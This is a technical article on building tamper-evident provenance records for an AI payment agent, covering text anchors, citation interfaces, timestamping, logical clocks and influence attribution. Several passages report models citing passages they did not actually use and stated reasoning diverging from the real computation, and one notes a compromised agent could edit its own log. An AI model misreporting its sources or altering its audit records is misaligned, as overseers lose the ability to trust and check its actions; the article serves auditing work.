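If the two companies agree on a new version of the contract with 900 extra characters of definitions at the front, the text at position 188,420 will be wrong. Software can then search for the quotation and find it at 189,320. If the quotation occurs more than once, W3C's rule is to treat every match as selected, but a reviewer can start with the one nearest the old position. If the new contract has a different account number, a search for the full quotation fails. A search for the prefix and suffix alone can still find the clause, and the reviewer can read the new number between them.

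To establish what the agent read, the reviewer needs the version from 3 March. Finding the clause in a later version only helps the reviewer follow its history. The W3C model has a field called a state, which can hold the date of the intended version and a link to a stored copy. Software must process the state before applying any selector. The model also lets a recorder note the program that rendered the document and refine one selector with another, for example by selecting a page and then a quotation on that page.

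A quotation puts the account number into the record in plain text. W3C raises a similar concern about copyrighted documents and suggests using positions instead when access to a text is restricted. The company can keep the quotation with the encrypted snapshot and put only the position in the log. The account number doesn't need a separate digest, because h3 already covers the whole chunk.

### What citation interfaces return

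Model providers offer citation features that link parts of an answer to documents. Many of the positions these features return refer to places in the answer rather than in the document, so they cannot be used as offsets to locate a passage in its source.

| Interface | Position in the source | Position in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Citations*, plain text | Character range | The text block that carries the citation |
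| The same, for PDFs | Page range | The text block that carries the citation |
| Google Cloud | Page number, if the file has pages | Byte range |
| OpenAI, file citation | None, only the file's ID and name | One index, where the citation belongs |
| LangChain's *Citation* | None, but it can hold an excerpt | Start and end index |

Anthropic returns the most precise positions of these. Character ranges count from zero, page ranges count from one, and both exclude the end, so a citation to page 87 alone starts at 87 and ends at 88. A developer can also divide a document into blocks, perhaps one per clause, and get back a range of blocks. Scanned PDFs without extractable text can't be cited. The documentation doesn't define "character", so a developer should test the interface with a string that contains an emoji. AWS's *DocumentCharLocation* defines similar character positions for Amazon Bedrock,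 its service for accessing AI models.

Google added page numbers to its file search in May 2026 (Solovyev and Dwivedi, 2026, *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal*). Google deletes the uploaded file after 48 hours but keeps the indexed data until the customer removes it. Unless the company has its own copy of the contract, nobody can open page 87 to check a citation to it once Google has deleted the file.

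In OpenAI's sample response, four citations point to the same PDF, two with the index 992 and two with 1176. These numbers are positions in the answer, so a reviewer can't use them to find the passage in the PDF, and the citations don't give a page number. The search results can include the retrieved text as an optional field, which a recorder should save. OpenAI's end index for a web citation is the position of the citation's last character, while Google's range excludes its end index and is counted in UTF-8 bytes.

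Developers can build their own citations instead. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* compares citing whole documents, blocks and ranges of lines. Line ranges such as L42-L47 are the most exact but harder for the model to produce correctly, so the guide recommends blocks, such as a contract paragraph, for most systems. The payment agent could reasonably cite a block that contains the whole account-number clause, while the retrieval software stores the exact character range.

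The recorder should take its offsets from the retrieval software rather than from the model's citations, because the agent may have read ten other chunks that the model didn't cite. A citation also doesn't show whether the passage influenced the payment. If the company has only an excerpt, it can search the extracted text for it. According to a comment in LangChain's code, reproduced in Supermodel's *Citation Class*, source positions are hard to extract reliably across file formats and encodings. The comment also says that no provider supports them, which is no longer true. The search works best when the recorder does it on the day of the payment, uses the same extracted text the agent's chunk came from, and stores every match.

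## How timestamps fix when an item was recorded and used

The digest and offsets of the contract passage are the same whether the agent read it on 3 March or a month later. To show when the agent read it, the provenance record needs a time. A single field called `timestamp` is rarely enough, because each item has several times that can matter to the payment. For the summary of the supplier's file, they might be:

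| Time | Example |
|---|---|
| Valid: when the fact held | The supplier has used the account in the summary since 1 June 2024 |
| Modified: when someone last changed the source | The supplier wrote the letter with its bank details on 20 May 2024 |
| Fetched | The company's software downloaded the letter on 27 February 2026 at 18:00 |
| Ingested | The letter entered the document store at 18:04 |
| Enriched | The nightly job wrote the summary on 3 March at 02:00 |
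| Read | The software put the summary into the agent's context at 14:31:02 |
| Acted | The agent sent the payment order at 14:31:05 |

If the record contains only the time of reading, the summary looks up to date, even though it includes nothing added to the store after 02:00. If someone changed the supplier's row at 10:00 that morning, the agent saw one account number in the row and another in the summary. The time of enrichment explains the mismatch by showing that the summary was created before the row changed.

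### What the system held at 14:31

Valid time is when a fact holds in the world, and recorded time is when the database held it. Suppose the supplier database stores both and keeps every version of the row:

| Version | Account number | Valid from | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20481937 | 1 June 2024 | 1 June 2024, 09:12 | 2 March 2026, 16:05 |
| 17 | 55120846 | 1 March 2026 | 2 March 2026, 16:05 | 4 March 2026, 10:20 |
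| 18 | 20481937 | 1 June 2024 | 4 March 2026, 10:20 | Still current |

To find what the system held at 14:31 on 3 March, the reviewer looks for the version whose recorded period includes that moment, which is version 17, with account number 55120846. To find the supplier's actual account number that day, as far as the company now knows, the reviewer looks at the valid time in the current version, which gives 20481937. So the agent read a wrong number that somebody has since corrected. If the database kept only the current row, the reviewer would see the right number and might blame the agent for ignoring it.

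The two times can also differ for innocent reasons. If the supplier changes banks on 1 March but tells the company on 5 March, the clerk enters 1 March as the valid date and the database records the change on 5 March. A payment to the old account on 3 March was correct given the information the company had at the time. Clerks therefore need to be able to enter past valid dates, but the database should set the recorded time itself.

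### Clock error and time zones

Computer clocks run at slightly different rates. Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), puts the error of a typical crystal clock at about one part in a million, or about eight seconds over three months. Software normally corrects the clock over the network, but this can fail unnoticed. A correction can also move a clock backwards, so that a later event gets an earlier timestamp.

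*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, suggests treating a timestamp as an interval from t − ε to t + ε, where ε is the possible error. Suppose a database logged an edit at 14:31:00 and an agent's machine logged a read at 14:31:03. If each clock may be wrong by one second, the edit happened by 14:31:01 and the read no earlier than 14:31:02, so the edit came first. If each may be wrong by two seconds, the intervals overlap and the reviewer needs other evidence of the order.

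Time zones cause larger errors. The payment at 14:31 UTC took place at 15:31 in Berlin and 09:31 in New York, so a log entry that reads "14:31" is ambiguous without a zone. Local time can be ambiguous even with the zone. In Berlin, 02:30 occurred twice on 25 October 2026, when summer time ended. A recorder should store times in UTC and keep the original text of any local time in a source.

### Tool calls that run at the same time

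Even on one machine with an accurate clock, an agent's actions can happen in a different order from the one in which it requested them. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes this in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. When a model requests several tool calls in one turn, LangGraph's standard component starts them all at once. Each call takes effect when it finishes, but the component collects the results in the order of the requests.

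If the payment agent requested a correction to the supplier's row and a payment in the same turn, the payment could go out first, even though the context would still list the correction first. In the paper's tests, the standard component produced 24 such reorderings. A replacement that finishes each call before starting the next produced none in 33 turns with several calls. If a company prefers to run calls at the same time, the recorder should store each call's place in the request as well as its start and finish times.

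### When clocks reverse cause and effect

In another version of the case, someone saves a false account number seconds before the agent reads the row. The clock on the database's machine is eight seconds ahead of the one on the agent's machine, which is accurate.

| Event | Machine | True time | Time in the log | Logical clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database saves the false number | Database | 14:31:00 | 14:31:08 | 41 |
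| Agent sends a query | Agent | 14:31:01 | 14:31:01 | 12 |
| Database receives the query | Database | 14:31:02 | 14:31:10 | 42 |
| Database sends the row | Database | 14:31:03 | 14:31:11 | 43 |
| Agent receives the row | Agent | 14:31:04 | 14:31:04 | 44 |
| Agent sends the payment order | Agent | 14:31:05 | 14:31:05 | 45 |

The payment went to the wrong account because of the false number. But a reviewer who merges the two logs and sorts them by time will find the payment at 14:31:05 and the false number at 14:31:08, so the change will seem to have come too late to affect the payment.

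The last column avoids this mistake by using a logical clock, a counter with no connection to the time of day. Under the rules in *Logical Time* (Blanton, 2025), each machine adds one to its counter whenever it does something, including sending a message, and each message carries the sender's number. The receiver sets its counter to one more than the larger of the two numbers. When the agent receives the row, its counter is at 12 and the message carries 43, so the counter jumps to 44. The payment then gets 45, which is higher than the false number's 41.

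Under Lamport's rule, an event that could have affected another has the lower number, but having the lower number doesn't prove that it could have. The agent's query is numbered 12 and the saving of the false account number is numbered 41, yet the query came a second later. To establish that the change preceded the payment, the reviewer has to follow the messages. The database saved the false account number, then sent the row to the agent, which received it before paying.

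The messages also limit how far off the database's clock could be, because no message can arrive before it is sent. The database recorded sending the row at 14:31:11 and the agent recorded receiving it at 14:31:04, so the database's clock must be at least seven seconds ahead. The agent recorded sending the query at 14:31:01 and the database recorded receiving it at 14:31:10, so the clock is at most nine seconds ahead. If the error stayed constant during the exchange, someone saved the false number between 14:30:59 and 14:31:01, at least four seconds before the payment.

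Logical clocks don't track anything that happens outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes another request on a different computer. The second request can get the lower number because neither computer has a record of the call. The same thing can happen when a clerk phones a colleague to approve a payment. The clerk could pass on the first request's number so that the second request gets a higher one, or the system could keep accurate physical clocks alongside the logical ones.

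Some proposed systems for agents rely mainly on counters. *AEP* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, uses a logical clock for its evidence and ordinary time only for network timeouts. After a restart, an agent sets its counter to at least the highest value in its stored ledger, so that new events don't appear older than saved ones. If a single recorder writes all the events, it can number them in order. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) recommends a central gateway that assigns these numbers. The payment record also needs ordinary times, because the reviewer has to compare it with the bank's records.

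### Getting a time from an outside authority

The company controls all the clocks and counters described so far. An administrator could set a clock back to 3 March, write a new record and give it a plausible sequence number. A supplier who disputes the payment therefore has little reason to accept the company's timestamps without other evidence.

RFC 3161 is an internet standard for getting a time from an outside party, called a time-stamping authority. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *RFC 3161*, specify the exchange, which for the payment record would go like this:

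1. The recorder hashes the record and sends the authority the digest and the name of the hash function. It should also send a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once. The record itself stays with the company.
2. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the digest has the right length.
3. The authority creates a token containing the digest, the nonce, a serial number and the time in UTC, such as `20260303143106Z`. It may state an accuracy, such as one second.
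4. The authority signs the token with a key that it uses only for timestamps, and sends it back.
5. The recorder checks the signature and the authority's certificate, and confirms that the digest and nonce are the ones it sent. An old response would have the wrong nonce. The recorder then stores the token with the record.
6. Months later, the reviewer hashes the stored record, compares the result with the digest in the token, and checks the signature and certificate.

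The token's time is accurate to within one second, so the authority created the token between 14:31:05 and 14:31:07, and the record existed by 14:31:07. The token doesn't show when the company first wrote the record. If the company had waited until 10 March to send the digest, the token would prove only that the record existed by then.

Accuracy also affects whether a reviewer can put two tokens in order. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, the reviewer can order them only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, which is the same test as for overlapping intervals.

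### When the authority's key expires or leaks

A signing key has a limited life, so Adams and colleagues advise timestamping old tokens again. If the company expects to need the record for decades, it should get a new token covering both the record and the old token before the old one becomes forgeable. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) explains why this preserves the original date. Nobody could yet forge the old token when the company got the new one, so the old token must be genuine.

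An authority that retires a key revokes the key's certificate. If it gives a reason such as replacement, the tokens it issued before the revocation stay valid, but if it gives no reason, verifiers must reject every token signed with that key.

A leaked key is more serious because the thief can sign a token with any date, including one before the theft. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can trust tokens from that key any more. The authority's log of issued tokens may help separate real ones from forgeries. A company can also get tokens from two authorities, so that one leak doesn't leave it without evidence.

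### Linking timestamps together

An authority could also backdate a token deliberately, as a favour to a customer. Haber and Stornetta make this difficult by linking each certificate to the one before. The service signs the following for request number n:

```
C(n) = (n, t(n), ID(n), y(n), L(n))
L(n) = (t(n−1), ID(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1)))
```

Here t is the time, ID is the customer's number, y is the digest the customer sent, and H is a hash function. L(n) contains the previous customer's details and a digest of the previous link, which depends on all the links before it. When the next request arrives, the service also tells the customer who made that request.

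Suppose the company asks the service on 10 March to backdate a new record to 3 March. The certificates that the service issued just after 3 March already contain other customers' digests, but not the new record's. The service can't prepare a certificate for a future date either, because it would need digests that nobody has sent yet. A suspicious reviewer can ask the next customer for their certificate, then the one after that. The remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of customers longer than the reviewer is willing to check.

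Publishing a digest of the chain makes the chain harder to forge. A company called Surety has used the scheme since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). A forger would have to change copies of the newspaper in libraries. The chain shows only that each request came between the ones before and after it, so it gives a precise time only if requests arrive often.

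### OpenTimestamps

OpenTimestamps uses the Bitcoin blockchain instead of a newspaper. Its creator, Peter Todd, described the process when he announced it in 2016. A server builds a Merkle tree from all the digests that arrive within a second. It passes the root to a calendar server, which later includes it in a Bitcoin transaction, usually combined with many others. Each Bitcoin block header contains a time and the root of a Merkle tree of the block's transactions.

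The reviewer checks the finished proof much like the Merkle proof for a contract chunk, by computing a root from the record's digest and comparing it with the root in the block header. If they match, the record existed when the block was made.

Creating a timestamp takes about a second, but the first version of the proof is incomplete. The calendar server supplies the rest after Bitcoin confirms the transaction, which can take hours. A company should download the complete proof as soon as it can, in case the calendar server closes.

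Todd estimates that Bitcoin's block times are accurate to within two or three hours in most cases, and almost certainly to within a day. This is too coarse to show whether a row changed at 14:30 or 14:32, but it can show that a record existed before the supplier complained a week later. The order of transactions doesn't reliably show the order of the agent's actions either, because it can depend on fees and batching, as Brömme notes. An RFC 3161 token gives a finer time but depends on an authority's key, so it works well alongside a Bitcoin timestamp.

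Neither method stops a company from timestamping two conflicting records and later presenting the more convenient one. Todd describes someone doing this with two versions of a chat log. Routinely timestamping every record, or a log of them all, makes this kind of selection harder. Haber and Stornetta add that by the time a company learns which records are incriminating, it can no longer alter them without detection.

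### Proving that a record isn't older than it seems

The timestamps above show the latest time a record could have been created. To establish the earliest time, the record must contain something nobody could have known before then. For example, a photograph of someone holding today's newspaper can't have been taken last week.

A randomness beacon publishes such values at regular intervals. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes one that can issue a signed, numbered pulse containing 512 new random bits every minute. If the recorder includes the 14:30 pulse in the payment record and gets the token described earlier, the company must have put the record together between 14:30:00 and 14:31:07.

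The earliest time applies only to the record as a whole, because the recorder could combine a fresh pulse with a copy of the supplier's row from last year. For the risk score, the company could send the pulse with its request and require the risk service to sign a response that includes it. The signed response would have to be newer than the pulse, although the data behind the score could still be old.

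A nonce works similarly, but only for whoever chose it. The company knows that its recorder generated the number at 14:31, but an outsider can't rule out that the company chose it days earlier. A public beacon solves this as long as nobody learns its values in advance. NIST can include outside values in its pulses to show that it didn't compute the pulses before a certain time, and its protocol allows users to combine several beacons.

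### A study that used all three methods

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, combined an RFC 3161 token, OpenTimestamps and the NIST beacon. The study tested whether the format of a written theory affects the program a language model builds from it. Panossian wanted readers to be able to check that the study's plan was fixed before chance decided which texts got which format. These are the main steps, all on 7 August 2026:

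| Event | Time (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Authority timestamps the sealed plan | 17:33:22 |
| NIST publishes pulse 1894079 | 19:28:00 |
| Software draws the assignment | 19:32:26 |
| Models finish writing the programs | 19:54:23 |

The sealed plan named the pulse in advance. Once NIST had published it, the software computed the assignment:

```
SHA-256(fixed label ‖ digest of the sealed plan ‖ value of the pulse)
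```

The first 16 bits of the result determined which text got which format in each of the study's 16 pairs. The token shows that the plan existed by 17:33:22, and the pulse shows that nobody could have computed the assignment before 19:28:00. Panossian therefore couldn't have adjusted the plan to suit the assignment, unless someone knew the pulse nearly two hours early. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published values.

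The OpenTimestamps proofs provide further evidence that doesn't depend on the authority's key. When Panossian checked copies of the study's 76 proofs, 71 had reached Bitcoin blocks, and the other five were from that day. The model provider gave times only in whole seconds, so the study's software rejected any response dated in the same second as the timestamp on the set of requests.

Panossian sealed the study four times and abandoned the first three attempts, each of which has its own timestamped account. One was abandoned after the models had answered all 320 requests but before anyone had computed a result. Panossian accepts that lessons from these attempts could have influenced the final plan, and that the evidence can't rule out undisclosed requests to the models outside the study's software. The payment company can't rule out unrecorded runs either if its agent can run without the recorder,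 because those runs would have no timestamps.

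## How a decision is linked to the items behind it

To find out which item caused the money to go to the wrong account, the reviewer needs a record of how the items connect to the payment. A provenance record can hold these connections as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Some nodes are data items, such as the supplier's row, and others are steps, such as the database query that returned it.

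If each arrow runs from a result back to what it came from, the graph for the payment looks roughly like this:

```
payment order     → decision to pay
decision to pay   → contract passage, supplier row, summary, risk score
contract passage  → retrieval → document store → text extraction → contract PDF
supplier row      → database query → version 17 of the row in the database
summary           → nightly job → documents in the supplier's file
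risk score        → call to the risk service → the service's own data
```

The reviewer traces the payment order back to the decision that produced it. From there, one path leads through the document store to the contract PDF. Another leads to version 17 of the row and, if the database logs edits, to the user who saved it on 2 March. A third leads through the summary to the nightly job at 02:00 and the letter of 20 May 2024. A fourth leads through the risk score to the outside firm and stops there because the company has no record of the firm's data.

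If each version of the row has its own node, every arrow leads to something earlier, so a backward walk always ends. In the graph that Wang and colleagues define, at most one step in a run generates each item, so the walk branches only at steps that used several items. The decision to pay used four items, so the walk branches there, but the graph doesn't yet show which of them mattered.

### Five relations and their tests

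Wang and colleagues define nine relations, each with its own test. These five matter most for the payment:

| Relation | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The decision used the supplier row | The log shows that the software passed the row to this step |
| Generate | The decision generated the payment order | The log shows that this step produced the order |
| Derive | The order's account number derives from the row | The later content is a copy, extract, summary or other transformation of the earlier content |
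| Support | The row supports the claim that the supplier's account is 55120846 | Someone who reads only the two texts judges that one justifies the other |
| Depend on | The decision depended on the row | With the row missing or different, the step would have acted differently |

The account number on the payment order, 55120846, is in the row but not in the contract passage or the summary, which both have 20481937. The reviewer can therefore tell by comparing them that the number came from the row. This would be harder if the agent had paid the right account, because that number is in both the contract passage and the summary.

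The test for support treats the first item's content as true, so the row supports the claim about the account even though the row is false. Other relations record the problem. The contract passage contradicts the row, and the corrected row of 4 March invalidates the claim. The claim stays in the graph but no longer counts as a justification. People can disagree about how much justification is enough, so the survey requires reviewers to set a threshold in advance.

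A step depends on the items that affected how it ran. A separate relation, trigger, links the step to whatever caused it to run at all. For example, the invoice's arrival triggered the payment, and the payment depended on the row that determined the account number. The order of events is not enough to establish either relation.

### Reading, relying, citing and justifying

Suppose the agent's explanation says that it paid under the contract's payment clause, and cites the contract passage. The reviewer then reruns the decision with one item missing or changed each time, and gets these results:

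| Item | Cited | Effect of removing or changing it | Supports paying 55120846? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier row | No | The account number changes | Yes, if the row is true |
| Summary | No | The agent chooses an ordinary transfer instead of an instant one | No |
| Contract passage | Yes | None | No, it names another account |
| Risk score | No | None, even with a very high score | No |

The agent read the risk score but didn't rely on it. It did rely on the row, which it never cited. The summary affected the payment because it mentioned that the company had paid earlier invoices by instant transfer. The company may have lost its chance to recall the money because of that sentence, but the sentence doesn't justify the transfer or show that the account belonged to the supplier. Wang and colleagues would record "use" and "depend on" for such an item, but not "support".

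### Instrumented, inferred and declared links

The links in a graph differ in reliability, so Wang and colleagues label each with its origin. The software that runs the agent records instrumented links during the run. People or models work out inferred links afterwards, by judging content or rerunning steps. Declared links are those the agent itself states.

"Use" and "generate" links are always instrumented, "depend on" links are always inferred, and "support" and "derive" links can be inferred or declared. More detailed logging therefore can't show that the payment depended on the row. The survey recommends logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on rules for judging support.

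A citation is only a declared link because the model writes it, and nobody has observed the model using the cited passage. Stated reasoning has the same weakness, since the model writes that too, and it may differ from the computation that led to the payment.

Citations can be wrong in this way. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took questions that a model had answered from retrieved passages, replaced a fact in the passages with a false one, and asked again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had answered from memory, meaning what it learned in training, if it repeated the original value. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. In the four largest of these models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

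These rates depend on the test. For one model, the share from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A supplier's account number is much less likely than the date of a famous event to be in a model's training data. The payment agent would be more likely to draw on memory for general matters, such as usual payment terms, and then cite the contract as the source.

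A common way to check citations is to have another model judge whether the passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that such checks did no better than chance at distinguishing claims a model made from memory from claims it took from the passages. One model made 35 claims from memory, and the cited passage never contained the value it gave. The checker still rated these claims as better supported, on average, than the claims that came from the passages. For something like an account number, ordinary code that compares the digits is a safer check.

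Training models to give correct answers doesn't seem to make their citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) used four datasets to compare three search agents trained this way with the models they came from. Only one of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in that one the trained agent's citations were less faithful.

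A link's origin doesn't show whether somebody altered it later, and the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed aren't reported to have tamper-evident traces. A tamper-evident record wouldn't make an inferred link correct. If a reviewer wrongly judged that the summary supported the payment, the record would preserve that mistake.

### Recording from inside the agent's software

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's PROV model to AI agents. An AI agent is a subtype of PROV's agent, and each tool call or model call is an activity. A model call uses a prompt and generates a response, both of which are entities. The graph also includes ordinary computing tasks and their data, so a reviewer can trace an error from a sensor through a model's response to a later result.

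The system builds on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A developer adds one line of code, called a decorator, above each MCP tool. When the tool runs, the system stores its inputs and outputs and links them to the agent. A wrapper around the language model captures the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness. If a tool relied on a model's answer, the system links the tool call to the model call.

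Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow designed for metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors at the printer collect data on each layer, and a physics model on a supercomputer predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layer. An agent then uses GPT-4o, running in the cloud, to choose among those settings. Each choice feeds into the next, so one mistake can spread through the whole part.

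In a preliminary evaluation, the team ran a simulated workflow across the three kinds of site because the live connection from the sensors wasn't finished. They showed five example queries, such as tracing a decision to its first input and finding the prompt behind a surprising choice. The queries show that one graph can connect records from all three sites, but the team didn't report how complete the records were or how much recording slowed the workflow.

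One query traces a decision's influence on later activities by following "used" and "generated" links. By Wang and colleagues' definitions, this finds every step the decision could have affected through its data, including steps that would have gone the same way without it. In the payment case, the same query would return the risk score along with the row.

### Recording from outside the agent

Decorators and wrappers record only the actions that pass through them. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) notes that agents on shared supercomputers often act directly through the command line and job scheduler, which leaves no natural point for capturing provenance.

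Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, describe a research assistant whose application watches the agent and writes the log. The agent has no tool for writing to that log. Each line records the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files the step read or wrote, with their SHA-256 digests. The agent writes a separate lab notebook of its hypotheses and conclusions. If it cites a chart there and later regenerates the chart, the application compares digests and flags the citation as out of date.

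The application can't monitor what happens inside a script the agent runs, so it compares the project folder before and after, and labels any changed files as observed outputs of that step. If a neighbouring step could have made the change, it labels the link as inferred. It labels anything the agent merely asserts as declared, and that label doesn't change.

| | PROV-AGENT | K-Dense |
|---|---|---|
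| Where recording happens | In the agent's tools and model calls | In the application around the agent |
| Prompts and responses | Linked to each tool call | In the conversation history, apart from the log |
| Actions through the command line | Only if a developer instruments them | The command and its effects on files |
| Main gap | Anything outside the instrumented code | What happened inside a command |

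The outside recorder also has gaps. It detects a changed file only if the file's size or modification time differs, and it doesn't record software versions. The log is in the project folder, where the agent can run commands with the user's permissions, so a compromised agent might be able to edit it without a special tool. Brueckner and colleagues compared their system with two others on twenty research tasks, but they scored the delivered files and didn't test the log.

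For the payment agent, the company could combine the two approaches by putting the recorder in a separate service that every database query, model call and payment has to pass through. The recorder would then have the full prompts, and the agent couldn't access the log.

### Cited documents and influential documents

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) measure correctness, citations and influence separately. They tested a small model with 3 billion parameters on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. For each question, the system retrieved ten passages and the model could cite up to two.

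The model answered 53.53% of the questions correctly and scored 71.55% for citation fidelity, which measures how well the cited titles match those the benchmark lists as evidence. The score combines precision (the share of cited titles that are on the list) and recall (the share of listed titles that the model cited):

```
fidelity = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If the model cites two documents and only one is on the two-document list, precision, recall and fidelity are all 0.5. The model was better at finding the right documents than at answering from them. But the score is based only on titles, so a citation can count as correct even if the passage doesn't support the answer.

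To measure influence, the system removes one document, generates the answer again, and computes:

```
influence = 0.8 × change in answer + 0.2 × change in citations
```

The change in the answer is the fraction of distinct words across both answers that appear in only one of them. If the answers contain ten distinct words in total and share six, the change is 0.4. With the same citations, the influence is 0.32. A document counts as influential if its score reaches the median for that question or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher.

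Faizan and Alharthi switched this test off for the full set because it would have required about eleven runs per question. The gap they report between citation and influence therefore comes from one worked example, which asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two documents. The removal test gave these results:

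| | Influential | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

The example shows that a perfect citation score can coexist with a very different pattern of influence, but the labels exaggerate the contrast. The ten documents had an average influence of 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest must have scored about 0.65 or more. Removing the "weak" cited document therefore also changed the output a great deal. Nearly every removal must have produced an answer that shared few words with the original, though on a yes-or-no question the conclusion could still have been the same.

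The method can also miss a document's influence. Removing the document might lower the probability of the model's chosen word from 0.9 to 0.6, but the answer would stay the same. For a payment, a reviewer could get a more useful measure by comparing the amount, the account and the type of transfer, and ignoring the wording of the explanation.

### When two documents contain the same fact

Removing one document at a time fails to measure influence when another document contains the same information. Suppose the row had no account number and the agent paid the right account, 20481937, which was in both the contract passage and the summary. If either item is removed, the agent can still take the number from the other. The test therefore gives both items zero influence, although the agent couldn't have paid without at least one of them.

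Business documents often repeat the same fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in two benchmarks of questions about long documents. In one benchmark, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had a copy of a required fact outside the place marked as the source. The researchers then tested four models on questions with copies. Between 41% and 56% of correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid the marked source, but not when they hid every known copy. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 30 of 32 answers stayed correct when they hid the marked source, and 17 did when they hid all the known copies.

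A fairer way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the items in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes when it joins. Let the value be 1 if the agent pays account 20481937 and 0 if it doesn't:

```
value with neither item = 0
value with the passage, the summary, or both = 1

removing the passage:      1 − 1 = 0
Shapley value of passage:  (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5
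```

The passage makes a difference of 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so it gets half the credit, and so does the summary. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows the same problem in teams of AI agents. When each agent has an identical clone, removing agents one at a time no longer measures what each contributes, because the clone does the missing agent's work.

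The drawback of Shapley values is that calculating them exactly for ten documents requires running the model on up to 1,024 combinations, while removing the documents one at a time takes eleven runs. In *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to choose passages for a model, one-at-a-time removal was a reasonable choice when computing power was limited, but it was less accurate and less robust than Shapley values.

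Giving each copy equal credit doesn't show which one the agent took the number from, and neither does hiding the copies, as Yuan and colleagues point out. A reviewer could instead put a different account number in each copy, rerun the decision and see which number appears on the payment order. But the conflicting numbers might change the agent's behaviour. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, the largest model flagged the false value in about a quarter of cases.

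The provenance graph can help the reviewer decide which items to remove together. If two chunks have overlapping offsets, or the nightly job wrote the summary from the contract, both items trace back to the same source. The reviewer can then remove everything that came from that source in one run. The graph won't link copies with separate origins, such as an account number that appears in both the contract and a letter, so the reviewer should also search the whole context for that number.

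## Which metadata a decision record needs

To rerun the payment decision with one item changed, the reviewer needs the exact text the model received, the model's version and its settings. If the recorder didn't save these on 3 March, nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. The company therefore has to choose which fields to record before anything goes wrong. A simple way is to list the questions a reviewer will ask and record whatever is needed to answer them.

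### Fields for each data item

| Field | Review question that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Source identity, including the version | Which file or row did this come from? |
| Digests of the source, the extracted text, the chunk and the string in the context | Did the content change, and at which step? |
| Offset, with its unit and Unicode form | Where in the contract is the passage? |
| Times of the last change, ingestion, enrichment and reading | Did someone change the row before or after the agent read it? |
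| Extraction version and settings | Did the extractor misread a digit? |
| Enrichment version, instructions and list of inputs | Which documents went into the summary? |
| Access rights | Who could have edited the item, and could the agent properly read it? |

The record should link to a dated history of who could edit each item, because access rights change. If a clerk loses the right to edit supplier data on 5 March, a list of editors printed in April won't include the clerk, even though the clerk could have changed the data on 2 March.

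For the summary, the list of inputs matters as much as the model's version. If the nightly job failed to open one letter, the summary would omit the letter's contents but still read normally. An auditor could detect the omission only by checking the list.

### Fields for the decision

| Field | Review question that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt content | What did the model read, and in what order? |
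| Model, version and settings | Can anyone rerun the decision under the same conditions? |
| Tool arguments and results | Which account did the agent ask the bank to pay, and what did the bank reply? |
| Policy checks, with the version of each rule | Which rules did the software apply, and did the payment pass? |
| Approvals | Who approved the payment, and what did that person see? |
| Delegation | For whom did the agent act, and within what limits? |
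| Code version | Did a software update change the agent's behaviour? |

The event format in Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype has separate fields for the action the model proposed, the action the software carried out, and the effects. If the model proposed a payment to 20481937 and the software sent the money to 55120846, the fault is in the software. A record that contained only the final payment would make this look like the model's mistake.

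Their format leaves out the model's stated reasoning. They argue that this reasoning varies between providers and versions and raises privacy concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The payment company should at least keep the agent's final explanation, so that the reviewer can compare it with what the agent did.

For approvals, they recommend storing the text the approver saw and a signature that ties the approver to that action. Suppose a manager clicked "yes" on the message "Pay supplier S-104 £18,400?" The message didn't mention an account number, so the manager approved the payment but had no chance to notice the new account.

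### A complete record for the payment

The record below has all of these fields. Times are in UTC and digests are cut to four characters. The tool arguments are in plain text to make the example readable, but the company would normally encrypt them.

```
DECISION        pay-0417
trigger         invoice INV-2291, digest 5c1e…
recorder        payment gateway 3.1, which the agent cannot edit

ITEM 1          contract passage
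source          contract with S-104, file version 2, PDF page 87
digests         PDF a41f…, text 09be…, chunk 7d20…, context e6c3…
offset          188160 to 189760, code points, NFC
times           modified 28 May 2024, ingested 3 June 2024,
                read 3 March 2026 14:31:00
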